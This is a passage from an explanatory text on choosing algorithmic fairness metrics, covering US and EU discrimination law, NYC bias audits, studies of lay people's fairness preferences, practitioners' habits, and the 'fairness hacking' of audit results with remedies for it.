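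That position is hard to reconcile with the third step of the statute. An employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective practice with less impact, and it can only recognise such a practice by comparing results across groups. An employer is probably safest if it chooses between models before using them on real applicants, keeps the protected attribute out of the model's inputs, and records the job-related reasons for its choice. These steps would not remove the risk if courts adopted the Office's view.

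### New York's impact ratio

New York City requires employers to report the acceptance ratio for automated tools that screen candidates for hiring or promotion. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, for the sex and race categories in the reports that employers file with the EEOC (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

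*Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, gives an example in which a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". In it, 44.7% of women and 54.3% of men score above the median, a ratio of 0.82, so an audit by sex alone would clear the four-fifths mark. But the city also requires ratios for combinations of sex and race, and only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The 25% is three women out of twelve, too few to support a conclusion without more data. An auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data if the summary gives the reason and the category's rate.

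The section on audits does not set a minimum ratio, so under this rule an employer could publish the ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could use the figure in a lawsuit. The audit also does not measure job performance, so it covers only the first step of a disparate-impact claim. In another of the city's examples, the vendor pools data from several employers, so the published ratio may not describe the tool's effect at any one of them.

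Few audits have appeared. Researchers who checked 267 employers found 14 audit reports and 12 of the required notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to November 2024 and found 44 reports, including audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. These counts don't measure violations, because an employer without a report might not be using a tool that the law covers. Most of the audits in the first study met the four-fifths threshold, but the researchers suspected that employers published favourable results and withheld the rest because publishing a bad audit carries a greater risk of legal trouble than publishing none.

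The city did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

### Where US law stands in late 2026

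Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 set out to eliminate its use "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The Office of Legal Counsel followed in June 2026 with the opinion already mentioned, which declares the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. In the Office's view, employers should be liable only for practices that suggest intentional discrimination. It presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job, and an employer need only show that a practice is rational and serves a valid purpose. A plaintiff who proposes an alternative must prove that it works equally well, and a reasonable dispute about its cost or effectiveness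 favours the employer. On this reading, employers would seldom be liable for a low impact ratio and would rarely need a formal study of whether their models predict performance.

Agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and employers have been unable to cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence since 6 July 2026, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The federal personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July, NT Lakis reports. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to end the workforce reports in which employers count staff by race and sex. One commissioner objected that disparate-impact analysis needs those data, according to Seyfarth.

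The EEOC intends to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines too, including the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the change would not bind other agencies that use the Guidelines.

But agencies cannot repeal a statute, and courts need not follow the Office's opinion. The three steps remain in Title VII, and rejected applicants can still sue. An employer that stops calculating acceptance ratios because the EEOC has lost interest could first learn what they are from a plaintiff's expert report.

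Some states have moved in the other direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Under California rules in force since October 2025, an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, can count as evidence in a discrimination case. Neither state prescribes a metric. Another executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" on the ground that avoiding unequal impact might force models to produce false results.

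### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin, than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Causal metrics and comparisons of similar people suit direct discrimination, while acceptance rates suit indirect discrimination. EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so judges decide case by case how large a disadvantage must be to count.

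Direct discrimination does not require a bad motive, and an organisation can justify it only under narrow exceptions, which do not include accuracy. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of accurate statistics. A calibrated score that uses sex can therefore be unlawful. Preferences for a disadvantaged group also carry legal risk. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a rule that automatically favoured equally qualified women in fields where women were under-represented. It accepted a similar rule two years later because employers could still consider each man's circumstances. A group-specific threshold that software applies automatically looks more like the rule in *Kalanke* than the later one.

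Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), argued that no single threshold could capture this case law. They proposed a standard statistic that judges could interpret, called conditional demographic disparity. An auditor divides people by a legitimate factor and calculates, within each division:

disparity = group's share of the rejected − group's share of the accepted

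At the invented university, most women applied to the department with few places. Women made up 72 of the 120 rejected applicants (60%) and 28 of the 80 admitted ones (35%), a disparity of 25 percentage points. Within each department, however, women made up the same share of the rejected as of the admitted, 20% in Department X and 80% in Department Y, so the conditional disparity is zero.

A disparity of zero in every division is equivalent to conditional statistical parity, so the proposal has the same problem of deciding which factors are legitimate. The two express gaps differently. If an employer accepts 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, women make up 58% of those rejected and 38% of those accepted, a disparity of 21 points. If only ten women apply and three are accepted, the acceptance rates stay the same, but the disparity falls to 7 points. A judge who saw only the 7-point figure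 might underestimate the disadvantage to a small minority, so an auditor should also report acceptance rates.

### Metrics that preserve inequality

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide fairness metrics into two kinds. A metric is "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would always satisfy it, as with equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity. Metrics that such a model can fail, such as statistical parity and conditional demographic disparity, are "bias transforming". The three argue that EU law aims at real equality as well as equal treatment, so an organisation should have to justify relying on a bias-preserving metric when past inequality has shaped the data.

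The division is useful because it shows which metrics rely on the labels being correct. But whether a metric preserves an injustice depends on what the label records. The argument is strong if the label records the decisions of prejudiced managers, but weak if it records a disease that really is more common in one group.

Legal scholars have questioned how far a fairness metric can show that a system is lawful. In an analysis of EU law subtitled "Why the Law Is Not a Decision Tree", Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues (2023) pointed out that fairness metrics and court rulings both rest on moral assumptions that often go unstated. Lawyers usually treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, but *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, argues that some of it is direct, for example when a model relies on a feature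 that is inseparable from a protected attribute. If this is right, an employer could not defend such a model by showing that it serves a legitimate aim or that its conditional disparity is zero.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves open which of these views to adopt. It defines neither bias nor fairness, as Barr and colleagues point out, and its recitals refer only to avoiding "discriminatory impacts and unfair biases". Providers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, must document how the system performs for the groups on which they intend it to be used. This means reporting figures such as accuracy or error rates for each group, but the figures need not be equal. Providers must also examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect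 and correct these biases.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, largely because the technical standards that are supposed to tell providers how to comply were late. In the meantime, Barr and colleagues recommend ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report on bias in AI. It defines bias neutrally, as a systematic difference in treatment, and fairness as treatment that respects "established facts, beliefs and norms" and is not influenced by favouritism or unjust discrimination, so a provider who follows it still has to decide which differences are unjust.

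## Asking the people affected

Organisations usually have some legal freedom to choose between fairness metrics. The choice depends partly on values, on which engineers have no special authority, so some researchers have asked the people a system would assess, using surveys, interviews and group negotiations. Their answers vary widely, partly because the researchers asked in different ways. Published fairness analyses rarely include this kind of consultation.

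### The first experiments

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked 100 online workers about predictions of crime and 100 about predictions of skin cancer. Each worker saw ten invented people, their true outcomes and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, and said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After each answer, software updated the odds that the worker was following each of four definitions of fairness: statistical parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates or equal false discovery rates. It then chose the next pair of algorithms to narrow down the definitions, for up to 20 rounds.

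The researchers had expected people to want equal error rates in criminal justice and equal accuracy in medicine, but statistical parity matched 80% of the workers on crime and 73% on cancer. Statistical parity is also the only one of the four definitions that a person can judge without comparing predictions with outcomes, so the software would count a worker who ignored the outcomes as supporting it. In a small check using a second version that displayed the gap on each definition, statistical parity matched 17 of 20 workers on crime but only 9 of 20 on cancer. Srivastava and colleagues describe the cancer result as a majority, although it is less than half.

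The results were different for loans. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 200 online workers to rate three ways of dividing $50,000 between two applicants: all to the one with the higher repayment rate, half each, or in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives about $31,800 and $18,200. Workers always rated it fairer than an equal split. When the applicants' rates were not too far apart, they also rated it fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate. The researchers call the principle behind the proportional split "calibrated fairness", which is not the same as calibration. The result doesn't show that workers preferred this principle in particular, because a proportional split also satisfies the rule that a worse applicant should never do better than a better one. The finding is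 also hard to apply to courts and employers, which can't split a decision between two people.

In a second experiment, 1,800 workers also learned the applicants' race. When the applicants' repayment rates were far apart, the workers rated giving all the money to the one with the higher rate as fairer than an equal split only if he was Black. None of the three fairness definitions the team tested allows race to matter in this way.

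### Do people understand the question?

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) explained statistical parity to 147 people as a rule for a decision maker and then tested them on it. One question was whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants (it doesn't). The average score was 6.2 out of 9, but seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would earn 3.5 points on those on average. People who said they had applied only the rule averaged 7.1, while those who said they had used their own idea of fairness averaged 4.9.

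A second survey gave each of 349 people one of four fairness rules to read. Equal opportunity stated in terms of false negatives was the hardest to understand. More educated people understood the rules better, and people who understood less tended to be less negative about the rule they had read. A lack of complaints may therefore mean that people are confused by a rule, not that they approve of it.

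In the largest survey, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States about hiring, an art prize and an employee award. Only 1,533 of the 4,000 got at least four of eight comprehension questions right, and they analyzed only those people's answers. Among these respondents, the most common choice was equalized odds in China, equal opportunity in Japan and the United States, and equal numbers from each group, regardless of how many from each apply, in France.

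Sasaki and colleagues suggest that French experience with affirmative action may explain the last result. They also admit that equal numbers was the easiest option to understand and the first on the list, so people who answered at random may have picked it. Only 241 French respondents had passed the test. The English questionnaire printed with the paper also describes statistical parity in the same words as equal numbers, with 100 men and 100 women as the example of a fair result for both. If respondents saw that text, we can learn little from the American figures about support for statistical parity.

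People also misjudge how well they understand fairness metrics. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers used a dashboard built to explain these metrics. Their self-rated understanding was only weakly related to their actual understanding, and the professionals judged their own no more accurately than the job seekers did. Only the time someone spent on the task predicted whether they correctly identified the disadvantaged group.

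### Negotiating a metric

An organisation that surveys people still has to turn their separate opinions into one decision. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this with four steps: explain, ask, review and negotiate. In a one-hour individual session, participants use software that explains eight metrics with plain definitions, charts and the individual cases behind each figure. Each participant then names three preferred metrics, the largest acceptable gap and their reasons. In a second one-hour session, participants review the definitions as a team and negotiate a choice that every member accepts.

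The researchers tried this with 18 people who had no AI background, using a credit model trained on the German loan data. Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first, six counterfactual fairness, five consistency and none statistical parity. Two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equal first. Consistency compares each applicant's prediction with those of the five most similar applicants. In this study and the next, "counterfactual fairness" meant attribute flipping, in which only one entry in a person's record changes.

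Even this small vote has no clear winner, because the result depends on how one groups the metrics. Conditional statistical parity received the most votes of any single metric. Individual fairness was the most popular category, with nine votes, against seven for metrics applied to subgroups and two for metrics applied to whole groups. Merging the group and subgroup categories produces a tie at nine votes each.

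The three teams negotiated in different ways:

- Team 1 eliminated unpopular metrics by majority vote and then split three against three. It agreed to use conditional statistical parity first, and counterfactual fairness when an applicant complained.
- Team 2 heard everyone's reasons, but nobody changed their mind, and the members would accept only a unanimous decision. To end the deadlock, they put conditional statistical parity first and added both individual metrics as backups.
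- Team 3 held a debate in which two members did much of the talking. It put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

Team 1's agreement is the most useful because it assigns one metric to monitoring the system and the other to appeals. None of the teams had to decide what the bank should do if its model couldn't satisfy both. A good objection can also be overlooked when a team reaches agreement. One participant had pointed out that employment and credit history depend partly on age, so comparing only applicants who match on them could hide unfairness to the young. The same person later proposed Team 2's compromise, which put conditional statistical parity first.

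### Choosing features and writing rules

In *I think this is fair*, the same research group (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) next let 30 people decide which features to check, again with the German loan data. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, participants selected and ranked the features they thought mattered for fairness, matched each with one of eight metrics or a custom one, and set a limit on the unfairness they would tolerate. The analysis covers the 26 who judged fairness by the model's outcomes.

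The 26 participants also considered features that are not protected attributes. Sex and foreign worker status were each listed by 21 people and age by 20, but 15 also listed whether the applicant had given a telephone number. One called its use "just nonsense". Together, the participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric. Counterfactual fairness appeared 31 times, a custom metric 28 times, equal opportunity 20 times, conditional statistical parity and consistency 18 times each, and equalized odds 10 times. Nobody chose statistical parity. Six people used the same metric for every feature, and the other 20 used two to four metrics. Most of the custom metrics combined existing ones, such as equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness.

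These counts are of pairs, not people. Each participant selected one to eleven features, so some influenced the totals far more than others. Even the most popular metric accounts for only 24% of the pairs.

Participants set strict limits. For example, those who chose equalized odds for foreign workers would accept an average departure of 3.2%. But they never had to weigh a strict limit against lost accuracy or fewer loans. The test data covered only 200 applicants. In a group of 20, a single decision changes the acceptance rate by five percentage points, so nobody could reliably check a limit of 3.2% for a group that small.

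The researchers had left out four people who thought fairness depended on which features the model used to judge ability to repay. Their next study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), shows how much that omission mattered. The researchers asked 18 people to describe fairness in their own words, then helped them turn the descriptions into 47 criteria that a computer could check.

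| Type of criterion | Criteria | People | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing metric, unchanged | 15 | 8 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers |
| Existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 | Statistical parity by sex, and no change in any prediction when sex is flipped |
| A new outcome metric | 6 | 5 | Among people with bad credit who want short loans, equal approval of foreign and other workers |
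| A rule about the use of features | 18 | 12 | Leave out sex, foreign worker status and telephone |

The criteria don't show that people reject the existing metrics, although only 15 of the 47 used one unchanged. Of the 29 criteria that concern outcomes, 23 use existing metrics alone or in combination. Three of the other six use the ordinary false negative rate, which wasn't on the list the participants saw. The list mainly lacked a way to object to the information the model uses.

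That objection deserves an answer, but removing features does not guarantee fair outcomes, as the health care algorithm case showed. An organisation that agrees to remove one should keep measuring outcomes for the people the removal was meant to protect.

### What preferences can settle

Statistical parity matched most workers' judgments in the 2019 study, but no one in the credit study chose it. The studies' methods differ enough to explain the reversal, though public opinion may have changed. The 2019 workers never saw a definition of individual fairness or conditional statistical parity, while participants in the credit study read about each metric's strengths and limitations before choosing.

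The three credit studies agree more closely, but they come from one research group, use one dataset, and have small samples with 66 places in total. Of the 30 people recruited for the second study, 29 had a university degree. They might one day apply for a loan, but no real decision depended on their answers. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and think people with a personal stake might have answered differently.

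Better studies would not settle how much weight people's preferences deserve. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate definition of fairness is the one that reflects people's idea of it in the setting. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this assumes people are good judges of what is fair. The objection is sound, since a survey in a prejudiced society will record the prejudice. But it applies to experts too, and if nobody consults the public, the preferences of the developer or the vendor decide by default. Saxena and colleagues more modestly treat public attitudes as one input to a discussion between technologists and ethicists.

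Affected people often know things that the organisation doesn't. Borrowers can say what a default cost them, which the bank in the earlier lending example needed to know before choosing a metric. In the study of 47 criteria, one participant wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas analyses of these data usually protect only the young. But a vote can't settle factual questions, such as whether arrest records are accurate, or make two incompatible metrics compatible.

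Majority preference is least suitable for deciding what protection a minority should have. If one person in ten belongs to a minority, a representative panel of 20 includes two of its members, and the other 18 can reject the only metric that would show how the system treats that minority. Luo and colleagues concede that adopting the most popular choices might not guard against society-wide biases. Preferences should therefore be used only to choose between options that already give every group an acceptable minimum of protection. Law and public argument about rights should set that minimum.

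### How to run a consultation

The organisation should first say which decisions are open and who will make them if the participants disagree. It should then go beyond a representative sample and recruit people affected by the system's errors, including some it has refused or wrongly flagged, and enough members of small groups to hold their own sessions.

Participants need to see how many reliable borrowers the bank would refuse in each group under each metric, and how many borrowers would default. Changing the order of the options and the way the errors are described between sessions will show whether the answers depend on the presentation. Participants should also be able to reject every option or object to a feature the model uses.

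People's understanding of the metrics should be tested, because their confidence is a poor guide to it. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* recommends giving more weight to the views of people who understand the metrics. But if education predicts comprehension, that would reduce the influence of less educated people, who may have the most at stake. Explaining the metrics again to people who don't understand them is fairer, and it can work. After sessions of about 95 minutes with a researcher's help, the 18 people who wrote their own criteria averaged 89 out of 100 on a test of fairness concepts.

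People should record their preferences privately before any discussion, so that confident speakers don't set the agenda. Once the participants agree, the organisation should test whether a model can do what they agreed on and report the results to them, including any loss of accuracy. Its published account should include any objections, especially those from members of the group at risk, and explain what the consultation changed.

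A poor consultation might be a ten-minute online survey of people who will never deal with the system. It would present three definitions of fairness without explaining their consequences or checking that respondents understood them. If 60% chose the metric the organisation's model already met, the organisation would then present that result as public support for the metric.

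## How practitioners choose in fact, and how the choice goes wrong

Putman, Lewis and Rudoler reviewed 312 peer-reviewed articles from 2015 to early 2025 on the fairness of predictive algorithms in *How is fairness measured in practice?* Two articles reported consulting people who use the algorithm in their work, and none reported consulting people it was applied to. Most of the researchers they reviewed had chosen a metric because others had used it before. Interviews suggest that developers in companies often improvise a metric or do without one. In both groups, people seldom choose a metric for reasons specific to the system, which makes it easy to pick whichever one the system passes.

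### What published research does

The articles used 144 mathematically distinct metrics, but only 19 appeared at least ten times. The median article used three metrics, and nearly half used one or two. Four-fifths of all uses involved metrics calculated from a confusion matrix. The table shows how the researchers justified their choices.

| Reason for choosing the metric | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
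| Earlier work had used it | 235 | 75.3% |
| A plausible argument, without evidence | 32 | 10.3% |
| Evidence that the metric is valid in this context | 15 | 4.8% |
| The article repeats an earlier study | 11 | 3.5% |
| None of these | 19 | 6.1% |

The 4.8% figure is slightly low, because 52 of the articles only discussed how their work might apply to fairness. Without them, the share would still be below 6%.

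Copying a metric makes sense when the aim is to compare methods. Almost half of the articles proposed a new fairness technique or measure, and 88% compared one algorithm with another. Such comparisons are easier to interpret if everyone uses the same metric. But a metric's use in an earlier article is a poor reason to rely on it when judging whether a particular lender treats its applicants fairly, since that article may have been about bail or hiring. Another 47 articles gave neither a formula for their metrics nor an explanation of them. Researchers use some names, such as predictive parity, for more than one condition, so readers can't be sure what those articles measured.

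Group metrics are also the most common in software engineering research. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* classified 95 studies, of which 56 dealt with group fairness, 36 with individual fairness and two with causal fairness. The most common metrics were average odds difference (26 studies), statistical parity difference (25) and equal opportunity difference (24), while counterfactual fairness appeared in two studies. The search covered only papers that mention both "software" and "fairness", so it missed much of the causal literature. Only six of the 95 studies dealt with the stage at which a team defines its problem, when it should choose a metric.

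Average odds difference, the most popular of these metrics, can hide serious unfairness. It averages the gap between groups in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. Suppose a model accepts 80% of qualified men but 60% of qualified women, and 20% of unqualified men but 40% of unqualified women. The gaps (women minus men) are −20 and +20 percentage points, so they average zero, although the model is far from equalized odds. Averaging the absolute gaps would give 20 points.

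### What developers do

Published articles reveal little about how companies work. In the mapping study, 82 of the 95 papers had only academic authors. Most evidence from companies comes from small interview studies, which can show what happens but not how often.

Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who work with AI in 23 countries, including some university researchers. Only a few described using explicit fairness metrics. One of them, a data science manager, listed statistical parity, equalized odds, calibration and several others. Many relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. One researcher said that a Covid-19 model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Some measured nothing related to fairness.

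Overall accuracy can't show whether a model works for a minority. If a model is correct for 95% of a group of 900 people but only 50% of a group of 100, no better than a coin toss, its overall accuracy is still 90.5%.

Large technology companies do more, though not in the way the research literature recommends. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from 2022 with 11 developers at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The developers worked on recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that people see. They started with metrics that one called "intuition-based", often reused from their own earlier projects. By the end of a typical project they had written more than five new ones.

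They had some good reasons to improvise. Most published metrics are for yes-or-no predictions about a few groups, while a recommender ranks items for thousands of overlapping groups. But about half of the developers struggled to reuse colleagues' metrics because nobody had recorded what the metrics were for. A company that can't explain last year's metric will find it hard to show whether its system has become fairer since.

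### What drives the choice

The available data is often the first constraint on the choice of metric. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), based on interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners, found that teams often had to audit their systems with little demographic information. Teams cannot calculate group metrics without knowing who belongs to which group.

Smith (2025), in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, interviewed 21 experts on machine-learning fairness about how companies evaluate recommender systems. Two of them described falling back on measures of overall inequality when they lacked demographic data. One example is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and approaches 1 if one person gets everything. If a music service recommends five musicians 90 times each and another five 10 times each, the Gini coefficient is 0.4, whether the second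 five are a random mixture or all women. The coefficient can show that a few musicians get most of the recommendations, but not whether the service disadvantages a particular group.

Toolkits also influence the choice by making some metrics easier to use. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a free software library, has functions for the three most common metrics in the mapping study and code for loading five of the six most common datasets. The toolkit may have shaped the research, or IBM may have included what researchers already used. Either way, a newcomer who uses whatever is easiest will repeat the usual choices.

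Toolkits can supply a tolerance as well. IBM's online demonstration treats a difference as fair if it falls between −0.1 and 0.1, and a ratio as fair if it falls between 0.8 and 1.25. The 0.8 limit matches the four-fifths rule from American employment law, but neither range depends on what is at stake in a particular decision.

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Agathe Balayn and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and studied how toolkits affected their work. They concluded that the effect could be good or bad, depending on the practitioners and their employers. A toolkit can prompt a developer to look for gaps between groups, but it can also leave the impression that the job is finished once the numbers are acceptable, even if the main harm doesn't come from the model's predictions.

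The law influences the choice of features and groups more than the choice of metrics. The developers Yan and colleagues interviewed learned from their legal teams which features they could not use. One of Smith's experts said that the definition of an under-represented group often comes from higher up in the company, because it depends on each country's laws. Researchers feel less of this pressure. Only 14 of the 312 articles that Putman and colleagues reviewed cited a law or policy to justify their analysis.

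Time and effort matter at every stage. According to Yan and colleagues, a company's specialist fairness team usually got involved only after a model had gone into live testing, and most developers could decide whether to follow its advice. One said their team would normally remove a feature on request, but anything requiring a lot of work needed "another broader discussion". An expert in Smith's study keeps a list of 12 to 15 identity characteristics and would test all of them if time allowed, but in practice the team tests those that seem likely to reveal the most.

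Companies also prefer metrics that are easy to explain. The same expert found group fairness the easiest kind to communicate to senior managers. This is sensible, because managers are unlikely to act on a number they don't understand. Another expert suggested starting with a simple metric and replacing it with a better one later. But the simple metric may become permanent without anyone asking whether it fits the decision.

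Several of these experts set no fairness tolerance. They make the model as fair as they can without reducing a business measure, such as user engagement, by more than a fixed amount. This is better than ignoring fairness, and it may be all that a company will permit, but it doesn't limit how unfair the model can remain.

### Fairness hacking

*Fairness Hacking* (Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff, 2024) describes how a developer can exploit this freedom. The name comes from "p-hacking", in which a scientist tries one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. A fairness hacker does the same until an unfair system looks fair. The paper distinguishes two methods and demonstrates both on real datasets.

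One way to shrink a measured gap is to keep the metric and change the attributes or groups being compared. Suppose a bank approves 30% of its 100 applicants under 25 and 50% of applicants in every older age group. The gap between applicants under 25 and the rest is 20 percentage points. If there are 400 applicants aged 25 to 39, the bank can instead compare everyone under 40 with everyone older. The younger group's approval rate is then 46%, and the gap shrinks to four points.

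Small groups give a hacker more chances, because their results vary a lot by luck. Suppose a model accepts 80% of qualified applicants in a large group but has only a 60% chance of accepting a qualified applicant from a small group. The tolerance is ten points, and the audit includes 20 qualified members of the small group. The model passes if it accepts at least 14 of them, which has a probability of 25%. If there are several such groups, and the model treats all of them equally badly, the chance that it passes for at least one is

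1 − (1 − q)^k

where q is the chance of passing for one group and k is the number of groups. With q = 0.25, this comes to 76% for five groups and 94% for ten. A developer who reports only the groups that pass will nearly always have something to report.

The other method is to keep the same groups and search for a metric that the system passes. The table uses ProPublica's counts for COMPAS and a tolerance of ten points, and its gaps are calculated from unrounded figures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

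| Metric | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in points | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of high-risk ratings | 59% | 35% | 24 | No |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% | 20 | No |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 21 | No |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | 4 | Yes |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 71% | 6 | Yes |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% | 3 | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | 64% | 64% | 1 | Yes |

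COMPAS passes four of the seven tests, so a vendor could publish only those four and truthfully say that the tool passed every test in the report. Balanced accuracy is especially misleading because it averages two rates whose racial gaps almost cancel out. COMPAS correctly identifies a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, but a smaller share of those who don't reoffend.

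The formula doesn't apply directly to metrics, because metrics calculated from the same people aren't independent. A system nearly always passes or fails some of them together, so adding those helps a hacker little. Others conflict when base rates differ, so a system that fails one may be more likely to pass another. A conflicting pair helps a hacker more because it offers two quite different chances to pass.

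Critics can also report results selectively to make a system look unfair. If a system treats everyone alike and a critic tests 20 unrelated attributes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The critic can then publish that result and leave out the other tests.

A standard defence against p-hacking can make fairness hacking easier. Scientists who run many tests often guard against false alarms by demanding stronger evidence from each test, for example by dividing the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests. A developer who wants to hide a real gap can exploit this correction by testing irrelevant attributes too. Suppose a gap between men and women would arise by chance only 1% of the time. It counts as significant if sex is the only attribute tested, but if the developer adds nine irrelevant attributes, the cut-off falls to 0.005 and the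 gap is no longer significant.

Nobody knows how common fairness hacking is, because published reports don't show the abandoned tests. Putman and colleagues mention growing concern that toolkits encourage "fairness washing", their term for reporting only the metrics on which a system does well, but they did not measure it. Fairness hacking doesn't require bad intentions, since a team with a deadline may stop at the first metric that passes and honestly believe that the system is fair.

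### Making the choice in advance

The most direct remedy is to write down the metric, the groups, the threshold and the tolerance before anyone sees the results, and to give a dated copy to someone outside the project. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, and it may affect fairness audits differently.

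Teams should still look for problems they did not expect. Smith describes exploratory evaluations, which search for problems, and confirmatory ones, which are meant to provide conclusive evidence. The recommender developers were exploring when they wrote new metrics to find hidden bias, and a strict plan would have stopped them from finding some of it. Teams could explore freely on one set of data, then commit to their metrics before calculating the official results on another. They should report any problem they discover after that and say when they found it.

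A tolerance is easier to debate when expressed as a number of people. If 2,000 creditworthy members of a group apply for loans each year, a gap of ten percentage points in the true positive rate means the bank refuses 200 people it would have accepted at the other group's rate. Managers who would accept a tolerance of 0.1 without comment may find it harder to defend refusing those 200 people.

### Stating the reason

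The plan should also explain why the metric suits the decision. Published selection guides can help, but a flowchart's result is a reason only if the team also records its answers to the questions. One of Smith's experts recommends writing in plain English what a rise or fall in the metric would mean for an affected person, and then looks for ways the metric could improve without advancing the original goal.

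This exercise reveals a weakness in equal opportunity. In the earlier lending example, the bank approved 75% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 45% in group B. It could close the gap by refusing 18 more creditworthy people in group A, which would help nobody in group B. A team that noticed this could add a condition that neither group's approval rate among creditworthy applicants may fall. Support for the exercise comes from an expert's experience and examples like this one, since Smith did not test whether teams that use it choose better metrics.

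### Choosing a ratio or a difference

A tolerance of ten points and a minimum ratio of 0.8 look similar but often disagree.

| Acceptance rates | Difference | Within 10 points? | Ratio | At least 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 5 points | Yes | 0.50 | No |
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | Yes | 0.80 | Yes |
| 60% and 49% | 11 points | No | 0.82 | Yes |

The two tests have the same limit only when the higher rate is 50%. The difference test is more lenient below 50%, and the ratio test is more lenient above it. A developer who can choose between them after seeing the rates therefore gets an extra chance to pass.

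A ratio is usually more informative when few people succeed, while a difference shows how many people the gap affects. Ratios become erratic when the rates are near zero, since one more acceptance can double them. The team should publish both rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

### Reporting uncertainty for small groups

Suppose the model accepts 14 of the 20 qualified applicants in the small group, or 70%, and 1,600 of 2,000 in the large one, or 80%. The gap is ten points, so the model passes. But the 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, runs from 48% to 85% for the small group's rate. For the gap, it runs from about six points in the small group's favour to 32 points against it, so the data are compatible with both no gap and a very large one.

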